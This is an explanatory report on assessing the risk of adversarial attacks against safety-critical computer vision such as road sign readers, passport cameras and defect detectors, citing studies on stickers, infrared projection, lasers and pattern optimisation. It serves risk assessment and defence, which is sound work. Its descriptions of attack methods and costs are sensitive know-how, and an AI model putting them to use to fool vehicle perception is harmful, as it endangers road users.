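# Assessing the Risk of Adversarial Attacks on Safety-Critical Computer Vision

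## Adversarial attacks on cameras and the questions a risk assessment answers

An adversarial attack on a computer vision system is a deliberate change to what its camera or scanner records, intended to make the software err. Computer vision software reads road signs for cars, compares faces with passport photographs, inspects parts on production lines and sorts X-ray images, and in each case a wrong output can lead to an injury or a security breach. A risk assessment estimates how likely such an attack is to succeed against a particular product and how bad the result would be. Much of the research tests only whether anyone can fool a given piece of software at all.

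### A stop sign with stickers on it

The best-known case is described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which to a person still looks like a stop sign that somebody has vandalised. They photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and a program they had trained to recognise American road signs labelled every photograph "Speed Limit 45". They then filmed the sign with a smartphone on a car driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and the program gave the same wrong label to 84.8% of the video frames they sampled.

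The program was a classifier, which takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, here the 17 most common signs in a US data set. It also computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each label. In a photograph taken straight on from 5 feet away, the wrong label, "Speed Limit 45", scored 0.64 and the runner-up, "Lane Ends", scored 0.11. From the same distance at an angle of 15 degrees, "Speed Limit 45" scored 0.39 and "Stop" scored 0.30. Both photographs count as successes in the 100% figure, although the scores were much closer in the second.

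A car's camera captures a whole scene, so the car needs a detector, which draws boxes around the objects in the scene and labels each box. Eykholt and colleagues tested a classifier instead, and cropped every image to the sign by hand before classification. When they cropped more or less at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the share of images with the intended wrong label fell to 70% on average. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes detectors as harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat many boxes of different sizes at once. Attacks on detectors can still succeed. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an attack called ShapeShifter that made a standard detector consistently mistake altered stop signs for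 other objects.

### What the attacker changes

The stickers are an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an input that someone chooses in order to make a model give a wrong output. "Model" here means the trained part of the software, such as the classifier. The modern form of the idea dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that a viewer could hardly tell, but a leading image classifier labelled the altered versions "ostrich". They coined the term "adversarial examples" for such images.

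Write x for the original image, as a list of pixel values, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and d for the perturbation. The attack succeeds when

f(x + d) ≠ y

This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label t, as with "Speed Limit 45", so the condition becomes f(x + d) = t.

Unlike ordinary noise, the perturbation d is chosen for a specific model. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the model still labelled about half of them correctly. Perturbations computed for that model, roughly a sixteenth as strong, reduced its accuracy to zero.

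In those experiments d could touch every pixel, since the researchers edited the image file. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, call this a digital data feed and contrast it with a physical one, where the attacker can only place something in front of the camera. A physical perturbation, then, is one that somebody makes in the scene, on the object or with light, before the camera captures the image. Someone with stickers controls the face of the sign and has no say over the trees behind it. Eykholt and colleagues expressed this limit with a mask M, a grid of the same size as the image, with ones where the attacker may change something and zeros everywhere else:

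f(x + M · d) ≠ y

The dot means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For example, suppose a row of four pixels has brightness 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, and only the middle two lie on the sign, so M is 0, 1, 1, 0. If the attacker wants to add 0.3, −0.5, −0.4, 0.3, the mask sets the first and last of these to zero, and the camera records 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2.

The mask also changes how the attacker can hide the perturbation. A digital perturbation can be too faint for a person to see, but a physical one has to be strong enough for the camera to register. So Eykholt and colleagues shaped theirs to look like graffiti, which people see and ignore. A printed pattern of this kind that covers part of an object is called a patch. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a review of methods for making patches, finds them effective for almost every computer vision task.

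All of these are evasion attacks, which target a finished model through its inputs. Poisoning attacks corrupt the data a model learns from, and an assessor handles them through controls on suppliers and data, with little attention to the camera.

### What the attacker knows

Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers they had built themselves, so they had full knowledge of how the classifiers worked. This is called a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows only what anyone can see from outside, such as which sign appears on a car's dashboard. NIST puts a range of "gray-box" attacks in between, such as those by someone who knows a model's design but not its trained values.

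The white-box result matters more for a real car if an outsider could obtain the model. Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker could reconstruct a close approximation of it by probing the vehicle's systems. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, writing that commercial sign readers are closed and that nobody has an effective general method of reverse-engineering them.

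The remaining type is the transfer attack, in which the attacker designs the perturbation on a substitute model and uses it against the real one. This works because different models share some of their mistakes, as Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013. They made altered digits for each of six models and tested them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1% depending on the pair of models, so an attacker who doesn't know the real model can't be sure how well the attack will transfer.

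By 2026, research on adversarial attacks had moved well beyond road signs. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies patches that transfer between vision-language driving models, and *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports black-box transfer of patches across five robot control models. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) still counts adversarial manipulation as a major threat to machine perception. Some attacks use simple patterns. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), from the University of Florida, describes projecting something like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle. The car behind, which used a pair of cameras to judge depth, underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking.

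### Why accuracy under attack is not a risk

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its impact. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the EU AI Act's definitions, defines risk by probability and severity, and NIST's glossary uses the same two parts. An attack that nearly always works but only makes a factory discard one good part may therefore pose less risk than one that rarely works but sends a car through a junction.

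Research papers usually report accuracy under attack, which is the share of altered images that the model still labels correctly, or the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's chosen result under stated conditions. Eykholt and colleagues calculated the attack success rate using only positions from which the model correctly labelled the sign without stickers, so that they did not count the model's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. Even so, an assessor can answer few of a risk assessment's questions from this rate.

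The 84.8% success rate applies only if someone has the model's internals, can compute a pattern and has a reason to stick it up at a junction. Recorded attackers have mostly used cruder methods. NIST reports that ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people wearing masks or presenting deepfakes or pictures of someone else. In another case NIST describes, attackers got images past a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages by cropping, masking and blurring them, without any optimisation. An assessor who tests only computed patterns may miss the attacks that occur in practice.

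A success rate on a research model does not carry over to the camera and software of a finished product. Wang and colleagues tested published attacks that hide signs from detection on four commercial car models. The original papers had reported 51.6% transfer success on average, but 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign, substitute model and car had no effect, an overall success rate of 6.67%. One likely reason is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so the attack has to work at every moment of the approach. Against certain functions of certain cars, however, an attack worked every time, so an assessor needs the result for the product in question rather than an average.

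The risk also depends on whether someone notices the attack. Laboratory tests don't include a driver who might brake anyway or a road crew that might remove the stickers the next morning. The chance of discovery varies between attacks with similar success rates. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that work only when headlights strike them at night, and flickering light that puts stripes in the camera's image but looks normal to people.

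Finally, a success rate gives all errors the same weight. When Eykholt and colleagues tried to make a "Right Turn" warning come out as "Stop", they succeeded in 11 of 15 positions. In the other four, the model misread the sign as "Yield" or "Added Lane". A targeted success rate counts these as failed attacks, although a car would have had the wrong information in all 15 positions. The consequences of an error also depend on location. A 25 mph sign usually stands in a residential or school district, as Wang and colleagues point out, and missing it there can kill a child, while the same misreading on an empty road may do no harm.

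Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023) make the best case for using the model's error rate directly, in *Safety-critical computer vision*. They argue that dust, lens flare or poor light could by accident produce the same pixels as an attacker, so the failure rate under attack is an upper bound on the failure rate in bad but ordinary conditions. They compare this rate with the limits in industrial safety standards. At the second-strictest level, equipment that runs continuously may fail at most once in 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,000 years. A classifier that handled ten images a second and erred on one in a million would fail about every 28 hours. They tested several versions of ResNet, a common family of image classifiers, and all of them failed far more often than the standards allow.

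This is probably a very loose bound on accidents. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as sitting in small pockets that random sampling rarely hits, and their results on noisy digits support this. The depth cameras are a partial exception, because the University of Florida team found that ordinary repeated patterns, such as the bars of a fence, can disrupt them without an attacker. For deliberate attacks, the bound has a different weakness because it accounts for neither the attacker nor the harm. It can still serve as a screen, since a model that met the limit even under attack would need little further work. The models tested so far do need further work.

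### Four systems and the order of the work

Which threats are realistic depends heavily on the application, as Assion and colleagues stress. Four systems cover much of the range of applications.

- A road sign reader uses a camera behind the windscreen to show the driver the current speed limit or to help control the car, and Wang and colleagues found evidence of one in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the US.
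- A passport camera compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport and opens a gate if they match.
- An X-ray classifier labels a scan as showing or not showing signs of disease, usually before or alongside a doctor's reading.
- A factory defect detector marks flaws in parts as they pass on a production line, so that faulty ones do not reach a customer.

A risk assessment follows the same steps for any of these attacks, ordered so that each step has the information it needs. For example, a success rate means little until the assessor has established what the attacker knows, and the assessor can't judge the harm without knowing what the whole product does with a wrong label.

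1. Identify the attacker and the goal, and write them down as a threat scenario: who attacks, by what means, through which weakness and with what result.
2. Describe the physical change, and test whether it survives the camera at the distances, angles and in the light that the system will meet.
3. Follow the error from the model to the product, keeping model-level success (the model errs on images) apart from system-level success (the product fails at its task).
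4. Estimate the probability that the damage occurs without anyone detecting the attack in time.
5. Rate the feasibility of the attack, which depends on the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it takes, and the impact, which is the severity of the harm if it succeeds; then combine the two into a risk rating. Carmakers do this with the tables of TARA, the threat analysis and risk assessment in the automotive security standard ISO/SAE 21434.
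6. Rank the attacks where there are many, because, as NIST says of risk assessment in general, no organisation can protect everything to the highest degree.
7. Choose controls, such as a second sensor or a human check, and rate the attack again with the controls in place. The risk that remains is the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

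## Identifying the attacker and the goal

An assessor has to decide which system is under attack and which harms count before naming an attacker. Carmakers start with an item definition, which lists the functions and parts that an assessment covers. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) draws the boundary of its assessment around a self-driving car's perception software, which takes camera images and passes a list of detected objects to the planning software. The road sign reader needs a wider boundary, which runs from the windscreen to the speed limit shown on the dashboard and, in some cars, includes the speed control. A boundary around the model alone would leave out the car's memory of signs it has already detected, and that memory probably defeated many of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial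 cars.

The signs are outside the boundary. They belong to a road authority, and the carmaker can't guard or clean them, so the assessor has to assume that an attacker can reach any of them.

The assets are the things inside the boundary whose loss or corruption would cause damage. For perception software, Pavlitska and colleagues concentrate on the sensor data and the neural network's behaviour and outputs. A sticker that makes the software mistake a vehicle for empty road violates the integrity of the outputs, because they are no longer correct. Delaying the outputs on their way to the planning software violates their availability, even if every label is right.

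Under ISO/SAE 21434, the assessor first identifies the assets and the possible damage, then links threat scenarios and attack paths to them (*Risk Assessment Graphs*, 2023). This order keeps the work manageable because there are far more ways to alter a sign than ways a sign-reading system can hurt someone. For each harm, the assessor asks which wrong output would cause it.

| Harm | Wrong output | Direction of the error |
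|---|---|---|
| A car enters a junction without stopping | No stop sign, although there is one | Hiding |
| A car passes a school at 45 mph | "45" where the sign reads "25" | Altering |
| A car brakes hard on a motorway and another hits it from behind | A low speed limit where there is no sign | Appearing |

An attack on sign-recognition software can take one of three directions. A hiding attack makes the software miss a sign that is in view. An appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there. An altering attack does both at the same position, so when stickers turn "Stop" into "Speed Limit 45", the software misses the stop sign and reports a speed limit sign in its place.

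An attacker who wants a car to drive through a junction needs its vision system to miss the stop sign, and doesn't need it to read the sign as a 45 speed limit. The classifier that Eykholt and colleagues attacked could not report that an image contained no sign, because it had to return one of its 17 labels for every image. To test an attack that hides the sign, the assessor needs a detector.

Sometimes the software detects an object and labels it correctly but gets its position or size wrong. Assion and colleagues give the example of a perturbation that shrinks pedestrians in the software's output, so that they seem further away. They also consider how widely the attacker needs the perturbation to work, whether on one image, in one kind of situation such as rainy days, or almost everywhere. An attacker who wants to cause an accident at a particular junction needs a pattern that works on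 one sign, but from every position along the approach.

### What to record about an attacker

Two attackers who want to cause the same error can pose very different risks, so the assessor profiles each one's motive, knowledge, access, resources and willingness to risk being caught. Motive usually determines which kind of error an attacker wants. Someone trying to stop driverless taxis would want them to detect obstacles that aren't there, while someone trying to cause a crash would want them to miss real signs or vehicles.

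An attacker's knowledge of the model has more levels than white-box and black-box. Assion and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see the model's confidence scores, those who see only its final label, those who can try only a limited number of inputs, and those who never see any output. The owner of a car that reads traffic signs sees only the labels and must drive past a sign for each trial. However, even the least informed attacker can photograph roads to collect images for training a substitute model.

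An attacker can also gain knowledge suddenly. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes a company that misconfigured a web service and let anyone obtain the training data and code for its face recognition service. After such a leak, an assessor has to revise every profile that assumed a black-box attacker.

An attacker who wants to alter a road sign needs a ladder and a few minutes alone with it. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023) also considers an attacker who breaks into the servers that supply a car's software and could then make similar changes digitally across a whole fleet.

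Resources include equipment, money and skilled labour. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?*, estimate that the equipment for one kind of laser attack would cost about $10,000, and anyone on the street could see the attacker setting it up. Labour is harder to estimate. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, the inputs the attacker tries on the model. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first, so a ranking by working time might have reversed their order.

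How visibly an attacker can alter an input depends on how much risk of being caught they will accept. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by how much freedom the attacker has. Under the strictest rule, people must not be able to tell the altered input from the original. Under a looser one, the input only has to look like something real, such as a plausible face. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone in private faces neither rule and can show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to follow the strictest rule and found none.

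### Three attackers at a road sign

Here are three complete threat scenarios for the road sign reader.

- A vandal sprays paint over a 25 mph sign near a school. The software can't tell a defaced sign from a stretch of road with no sign, so the dashboard keeps showing the 40 mph limit of the previous road, and a driver who relies on it passes the school too fast.
- A targeted attacker wants one make of car to run a stop sign, so that the crash looks like the manufacturer's fault. The attacker computes a pattern on a substitute model and fixes it to the sign at a busy junction. The real model shares some of the substitute's mistakes, so cars of that make do not report the sign, and one of them drives into crossing traffic.
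- A researcher rents the same make of car and puts computed patterns on a replica sign on a closed road. The car misreads the sign because of the same shared mistakes, and after the researcher publishes the result, the manufacturer has to issue an update.

A vandal who defaces a road sign may not know that cars read signs, needs only a can of paint, and isn't very worried about getting caught. The driver is a fairly good safeguard against vandalism, because the paint is as obvious to a person as to the camera. A targeted attacker needs a car of the right make, skill in machine learning and probably months of work, and has a strong reason to stay hidden. The driver is a weaker safeguard against this attacker, especially a driver who has stopped paying attention, and a driverless taxi has no driver to notice the attack.

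Researchers work openly and don't harm road users, but their publications could save a later attacker most of the effort. How much they save depends on whether the published method works when others use it. Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried to reproduce a leading sign attack from its paper and code. In simulated viewing conditions, their average success rate was 75.37%, close to the original 77.53%. When they printed the patches and fixed them to a real stop sign in a laboratory, a small change in the camera's angle could undo the attack. With limited time, they never found a reliable way to make patches that worked. A targeted attacker with a published method would still need considerable skill, at least with the tools of 2023.

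For the other three systems, the people who gain are different, and so is the error they want.

| System | Who gains from which error | Direction | An easier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport camera | A traveller with someone else's passport, if the camera accepts the two faces as the same person | Altering | A disguise that also fools a border officer |
| X-ray classifier | A clinic that charges for treatment, if the software reports a disease the patient doesn't have | Appearing | A false entry in the patient's record |
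| Factory defect detector | A supplier of faulty parts, if the flaws go unmarked | Hiding | A forged inspection certificate |

### The easier-method test

The last column comes from Gilmer and colleagues' argument that an attacker wants a real-world result, and fooling a model is only one way to get it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash at a junction can put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. A fallen sign defeats every model, in any light and from any angle, and knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs already get knocked down, too. An attacker willing to knock one down has little reason to spend months on a pattern that may not transfer to the real car.

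The same reasoning applies to several other proposed attacks. A pattern on a number plate might make a traffic camera misread it, but people can review the photographs. A driver who wants to avoid fines would do better with something like fake mud, which also hides the plate from the reviewer. Gilmer and colleagues expect an attacker at a face check with a guard on duty to prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses that fool only the software. Similarly, Raff and colleagues argue that an intruder who could alter a hospital scan without anyone noticing could change the diagnosis in the medical record with much less work.

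Hamon and Junklewitz's rule for assessors is that an elaborate attack should not count as very likely if an attacker could get the same result another way with fewer resources. The rule lowers the likelihood of that attack path, but not the harm. An assessor who removes a computed pattern from the list of attacks still has to include simpler ones, such as covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over. The same controls may well work against both kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that self-driving cars have to cope with missing stop signs anyway, because the wind blows some of them over, and a car that can do this is also safer when someone hides a sign from its camera.

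There are three replies, and each concerns an attacker who wants something more specific than a crash.

Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable change may let the attacker deny responsibility, or keep the attack going longer before anyone discovers it. A road crew will soon replace a sign lying on the ground, whereas one with a few stickers on it might stay up for months. They regard subtlety as an advantage to the attacker, who could still use a cruder method if the subtle one failed.

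A computed pattern can also affect machines without affecting people. A bag over a stop sign endangers everyone who approaches the junction, and the first driver to notice it may call the police. A bag is also useless to a targeted attacker, who wants one make of car to fail while all the others stop normally. This seems to be the strongest of the three replies, but it depends on whether an attentive person is driving. If so, selectivity works against the attacker, because the driver can still read the sign. Selectivity matters much more for cars with no driver.

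Hamon and Junklewitz write that their analysis would change substantially if someone could carry out the attack across a fleet. Cars with the same software make the same mistakes, so an attacker has to design the attack only once. If the attack uses stickers, however, somebody still has to visit every sign. An attacker who breaks into the manufacturer's servers avoids that work, but anyone with that much access probably has simpler ways to do damage, as Raff and colleagues argue about white-box attackers in general.

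The computed pattern is therefore a sensible choice for a narrow group of attackers, those who have a grudge against a particular manufacturer or its cars, are highly skilled and need to stay hidden. Raff and colleagues expect this group to grow because, as companies close off the simpler routes, adversarial attacks will eventually take the least effort. They already see a special risk for governments, whose adversaries include other states, and for banks, where the rewards are high.

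### Attacks outside research

If real attackers prefer easier methods, most recorded incidents should be crude attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples. They then looked at about 9,000 pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used old, simple tricks, as in the phishing case that NIST describes. The team was more cautious than the paper's title about whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)".

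Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases described as real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. None involved a vehicle, and researchers carried out several of them. The clearest crime was a fraud on a Chinese government tax office. Thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check and obtained $77 million.

Recent attacks on driverless taxis in Denver used traffic cones. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that police link one man to about 30 incidents since Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, started service in the city in September. According to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026), the man pulls up in front of a taxi, sets out cones and throws eggs at the car. The software treats the cones as the edge of a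 no-go zone. The incidents have cost Waymo about $2,000, and the district attorney's office has brought no charges because it found no damage. *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026) reports that the man's car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival rideshare company. This suggests a motive, but nobody has confirmed it.

These attacks do not require the system to misclassify anything. The cones are real, and the taxis stop because the software responds to cones as its designers intended. An assessor who listed only the harms caused by misread objects would miss these attacks, even though they achieve the attacker's goal with a few cones. The equivalent attack on the road sign reader is to steal a genuine speed limit sign and put it up on the wrong road.

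*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) has a scale that helps to place such evidence.

The four levels in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* run from theoretical research with no particular application to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice. The cones belong on the highest level. Computed patterns on road signs belong lower, because only researchers have tried them on real cars.

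The absence of recorded attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because many attacks may go unreported. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database depends on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, and its entries also include discrimination and misinformation. Eggs thrown at a taxi make the news, but if a car misses a stop sign with a few stickers on it, the owner will probably blame the car and nobody will file a report. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also warns that attacks on machine learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise.

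A rough calculation shows that the upper limit on the attack rate depends heavily on how many attacks people recognise. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Stumpf, and add about 4 million a week. If events occur at random, zero events in n miles gives an upper limit on their rate of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If Waymo had recorded no attack with a computed pattern over that distance, the limit would be one attack per 90 million miles. But if people recognised only one attack in a hundred, the limit would be a hundred times higher, or one per 900,000 miles. At the current mileage, that would allow more than four attacks a week.

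Even this limit assumes that attacks occur at random, but one man was behind about 30 incidents in Denver. He could stop, or others could copy him. The records are therefore good reason to include crude attacks in every list of threat scenarios and to expect them before computed ones, but an assessor can't calculate a probability for either from these records. Hamon and Junklewitz call the likelihood of their own traffic sign scenario "hard to estimate". The automotive method avoids this problem by having assessors rate how feasible an attack is, which they can judge without a count of past incidents.

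## Describing the physical change and testing whether it survives the camera

A threat scenario includes a brief description of the means of attack, such as a computed pattern fixed to a stop sign. Before anyone can test the attack, the assessor has to write down what changes in front of the camera, who might notice, how long the change lasts and how close the attacker has to get. Most of these details depend on where the perturbation acts. An attacker can alter the object, shine light on it, put something in front of the lens, or interfere with the camera's sensor.

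### Where the perturbation acts

| Place | Reach | Visibility | Persistence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object (stickers, posters) | Every camera that passes, from up to 30 m away in tests | Anyone can see it, though it may look like graffiti or advertising | Until someone removes it | A few minutes at the object, or a spot nearby for a poster |
| Light projected onto the object | Every camera that passes while the lamp is on | People can see ordinary light but not infrared | Only while the lamp is on and the surroundings are dim enough | A hiding place a few metres away, without touching the object |
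| Between object and lens (film, small display) | One camera, but every object in its view | Hard to see from the street, though the camera's owner may find it | Until someone removes it | Contact with the camera or the glass in front of it |
| On the sensor (lasers, radio interference, sound) | One camera, from a few centimetres to about 10 m away | A laser may be visible, but radio signals and ultrasound are not | Only while the equipment is running | A clear line to the lens, or equipment close to the camera |

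Stickers and posters work on every camera that passes, and the attacker doesn't always have to touch a sign. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, printed posters 60 cm square that sign detectors classify as a stop sign or a 5 km/h limit. An attacker could put one on a billboard or the back of a vehicle. Of 121 people shown the images, 21% took the attack for a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, so passers-by may well notice one, even if they don't know what it is for.

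An attack that uses projected light leaves no trace once the light is off. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected patterns onto road signs in near-infrared light, which people can't see but many camera sensors register. The equipment cost less than $50, took under a minute to set up and was small enough to hide behind a bush. The attack needs a camera without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues report that many carmakers leave the filter out because it makes cameras perform worse in poor light, so an assessor should check whether the camera has one before testing.

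The infrared attack also needs fairly dim surroundings. Even with the stronger of two lamps, it worked only up to 1,100 lux, measured at the sign. Ma and colleagues give about 7,000 lux for a cloudy day and 18,000 for a sunny one, so this attack is mainly a threat at dusk, at night and in deep shade. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which studies patterns that imitate natural damage to signs, notes that attacks using shadows, reflections and neon beams often depend on particular lighting too.

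A device in front of the lens can affect every sign along a route. Han, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, built one slightly larger than a smartwatch. It overlays a pattern on the scene, and a second sensor identifies the next sign so that the device can switch patterns. Daylight weakens the overlay less than it weakens a projector's image because the display is so close to the lens, but attacks on detectors still lost strength in bright light. Most of the evidence comes from model signs 3 cm wide, seen from up to 47 cm away to imitate a full-size sign at 12 metres. A real car's camera sits behind the windscreen, so the attacker would have to get into the car or fix something to the glass. Many self-driving cars can also detect an obstructed camera.

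Attacks on the sensor don't require a pattern on any object. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers on the security of camera systems and rated the range of each attack. Lasers could blind a camera from up to about 10 metres. Sound waves that shake a movable lens worked only within 10 centimetres, and an electromagnetic attack on one type of sensor worked within a metre.

An electromagnetic attack removes rows of the image, leaving strips of false colour across the picture. Liao, Yan and colleagues, in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, simulated this on 10,000 driving photographs. In daytime scenes, the best of three models fell from 0.829 to 0.327 on a standard detection score that runs from 0 to 1. To check the simulation, they compared it with real attacks on 100 ordinary photographs and found no statistically significant difference. That doesn't prove there is none,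 so these figures are estimates until someone repeats the test on a car. Earlier work had shown that a device the size of a credit card, placed near a car's camera, can carry out the attack while the car is running.

### From the lens to the model

A perturbation has to survive several steps before it reaches the model. Kühr and colleagues describe the usual order.

1. The lens focuses light onto the sensor. With distance, the object covers fewer pixels.
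2. A colour filter covers the sensor, so that each pixel measures only one colour. The most common filter repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green pixels, but many car cameras replace some of these with clear pixels that register all colours.
3. The sensor turns light into numbers. Most modern sensors do this row by row, which is why a flickering lamp can put stripes in the picture.
4. The image processor fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, corrects brightness and colour, and often shrinks or compresses the picture.
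5. The model receives the result. Software at this stage may also send new exposure settings back to the camera, so a bright light in one frame can change how the next one looks.

A stop sign covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and the camera has a 60-degree field of view, the picture covers a width of about 35 metres at a distance of 30 metres, so a stop sign 76 cm wide is about 42 pixels across. At 10 metres, it is about 126 pixels across.

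The camera loses fine detail first. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a change of distance mixes neighbouring colours. Suppose a row of small squares on a patch has brightness 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, and each square fills one pixel. From twice as far away, each pixel covers two squares and records their average, so the camera records 0.5, 0.5 and the pattern disappears. A coarser row of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 is recorded as 0.9, 0.1, so its pattern survives. A pattern that works at 5 metres may therefore have no effect at 25 metres.

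Image processing can also defeat an attack that doesn't rely on fine detail. Kühr and colleagues placed a real stop sign 10 metres from a camera and set the laser of an ordinary rangefinder directly below it, pointing into the lens. An object detector found the sign with a score of 0.9996 when the laser was off, but didn't find it when the laser was on. They then switched on high-dynamic-range imaging, which combines pictures taken with different exposures so that a very bright spot no longer hides what is around it. The detector found the sign again, with a score of 0.9895.

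The laser also caused an appearing error, making the detector report a building as a train with a score of 0.9923. The high-dynamic-range setting undid the hiding error but not this one, and the false train still scored 0.9672. This was a single scene with a cheap camera module, so it doesn't show how often the setting would protect a car. It does mean that an assessor who tests a camera with different settings from those in the finished product may get the wrong answer.

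### Optimising a pattern for many views

An attacker who expects the camera to distort a pattern can allow for this in advance. The usual method is expectation over transformations, which means optimising a pattern for its average effect over simulated angles, distances and lighting. Let t be one simulated view, such as "from 20 degrees to the left, in dim light", and T the whole set of views. Let p be the model's confidence in the wrong label that the attacker wants. As before, x is the original image, M marks the area the attacker can change and d is the perturbation. The attacker looks for the d that makes this average as high as possible:

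average over all t in T of p( t(x + M · d) )

Suppose pattern A produces a confidence of 0.98 from straight ahead, 0.15 from the side and 0.10 in dim light, while pattern B produces 0.70, 0.60 and 0.65 under the same conditions. A is stronger from straight ahead, but its average is 0.41 and B's is 0.65, so the method selects B.

Researchers also score a finished pattern by the share of simulated views in which the attack succeeds, which they call its robustness. If T leaves out something that happens on real roads, the score won't reflect it. If the attacker and the tester use the same T, the score will probably be too high.

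### The Joint Research Centre study

In their 2023 study for the Joint Research Centre, Hamon and Junklewitz divided the feasibility of an attack into reproducibility and applicability. Reproducibility is whether an analyst can rebuild the attack from the published paper and code and get the same results. Applicability is whether the attack works in uncontrolled conditions, once someone has printed the pattern and put it on a sign.

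They chose GRAPHITE, a method of making patches for road signs, because it was the most advanced one that came with adequate documentation and code. They used its white-box version against a classifier trained on German road signs, with ten types of sign.

Rebuilding the attack took considerable work because the paper left out several settings and the published code had faults that the team had to fix. Their version produced almost the same patterns as the original, with typical differences of 2 to 5 brightness levels out of 255. Average robustness was also close, at 75.37% compared with 77.53% in the original.

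Hamon and Junklewitz then tested the patterns under a different set of simulated transformations, and average robustness fell to 54.97%. It was also lower, at 68.44%, with no transformations, which is odd because an undistorted picture should be easier to attack. They took both results as a sign that the patterns may fit the original set of views too closely. An assessor who had relied on the published figure would have overestimated the attack's robustness by more than 20 percentage points before printing anything.

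The applicability tests included disturbances that a real attack would meet, such as a patch stuck on slightly crooked, a shift in its printed colour, or a change in the light. Robustness was 0.70 before these were added. Brightening the picture reduced it to 0.35, and a change of perspective alone reduced it to 0.23. With all the disturbances combined, it was between 0.07 and 0.18, depending on whether the picture was brighter or darker and its colours stronger or weaker.

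The low end of that range is roughly what independent disturbances would produce. Four of the five have separate results, and multiplying their effects gives about 0.10. Several mild disturbances combined can therefore stop an attack that survives each one alone, and a test that varies one condition at a time will miss this.

For the laboratory test on a real stop sign, the team printed the patches on ordinary A4 paper and placed them as precisely as possible. The attack was sensitive to distance and camera angle, but lighting made relatively little difference. The team reported examples from this test but no success rate.

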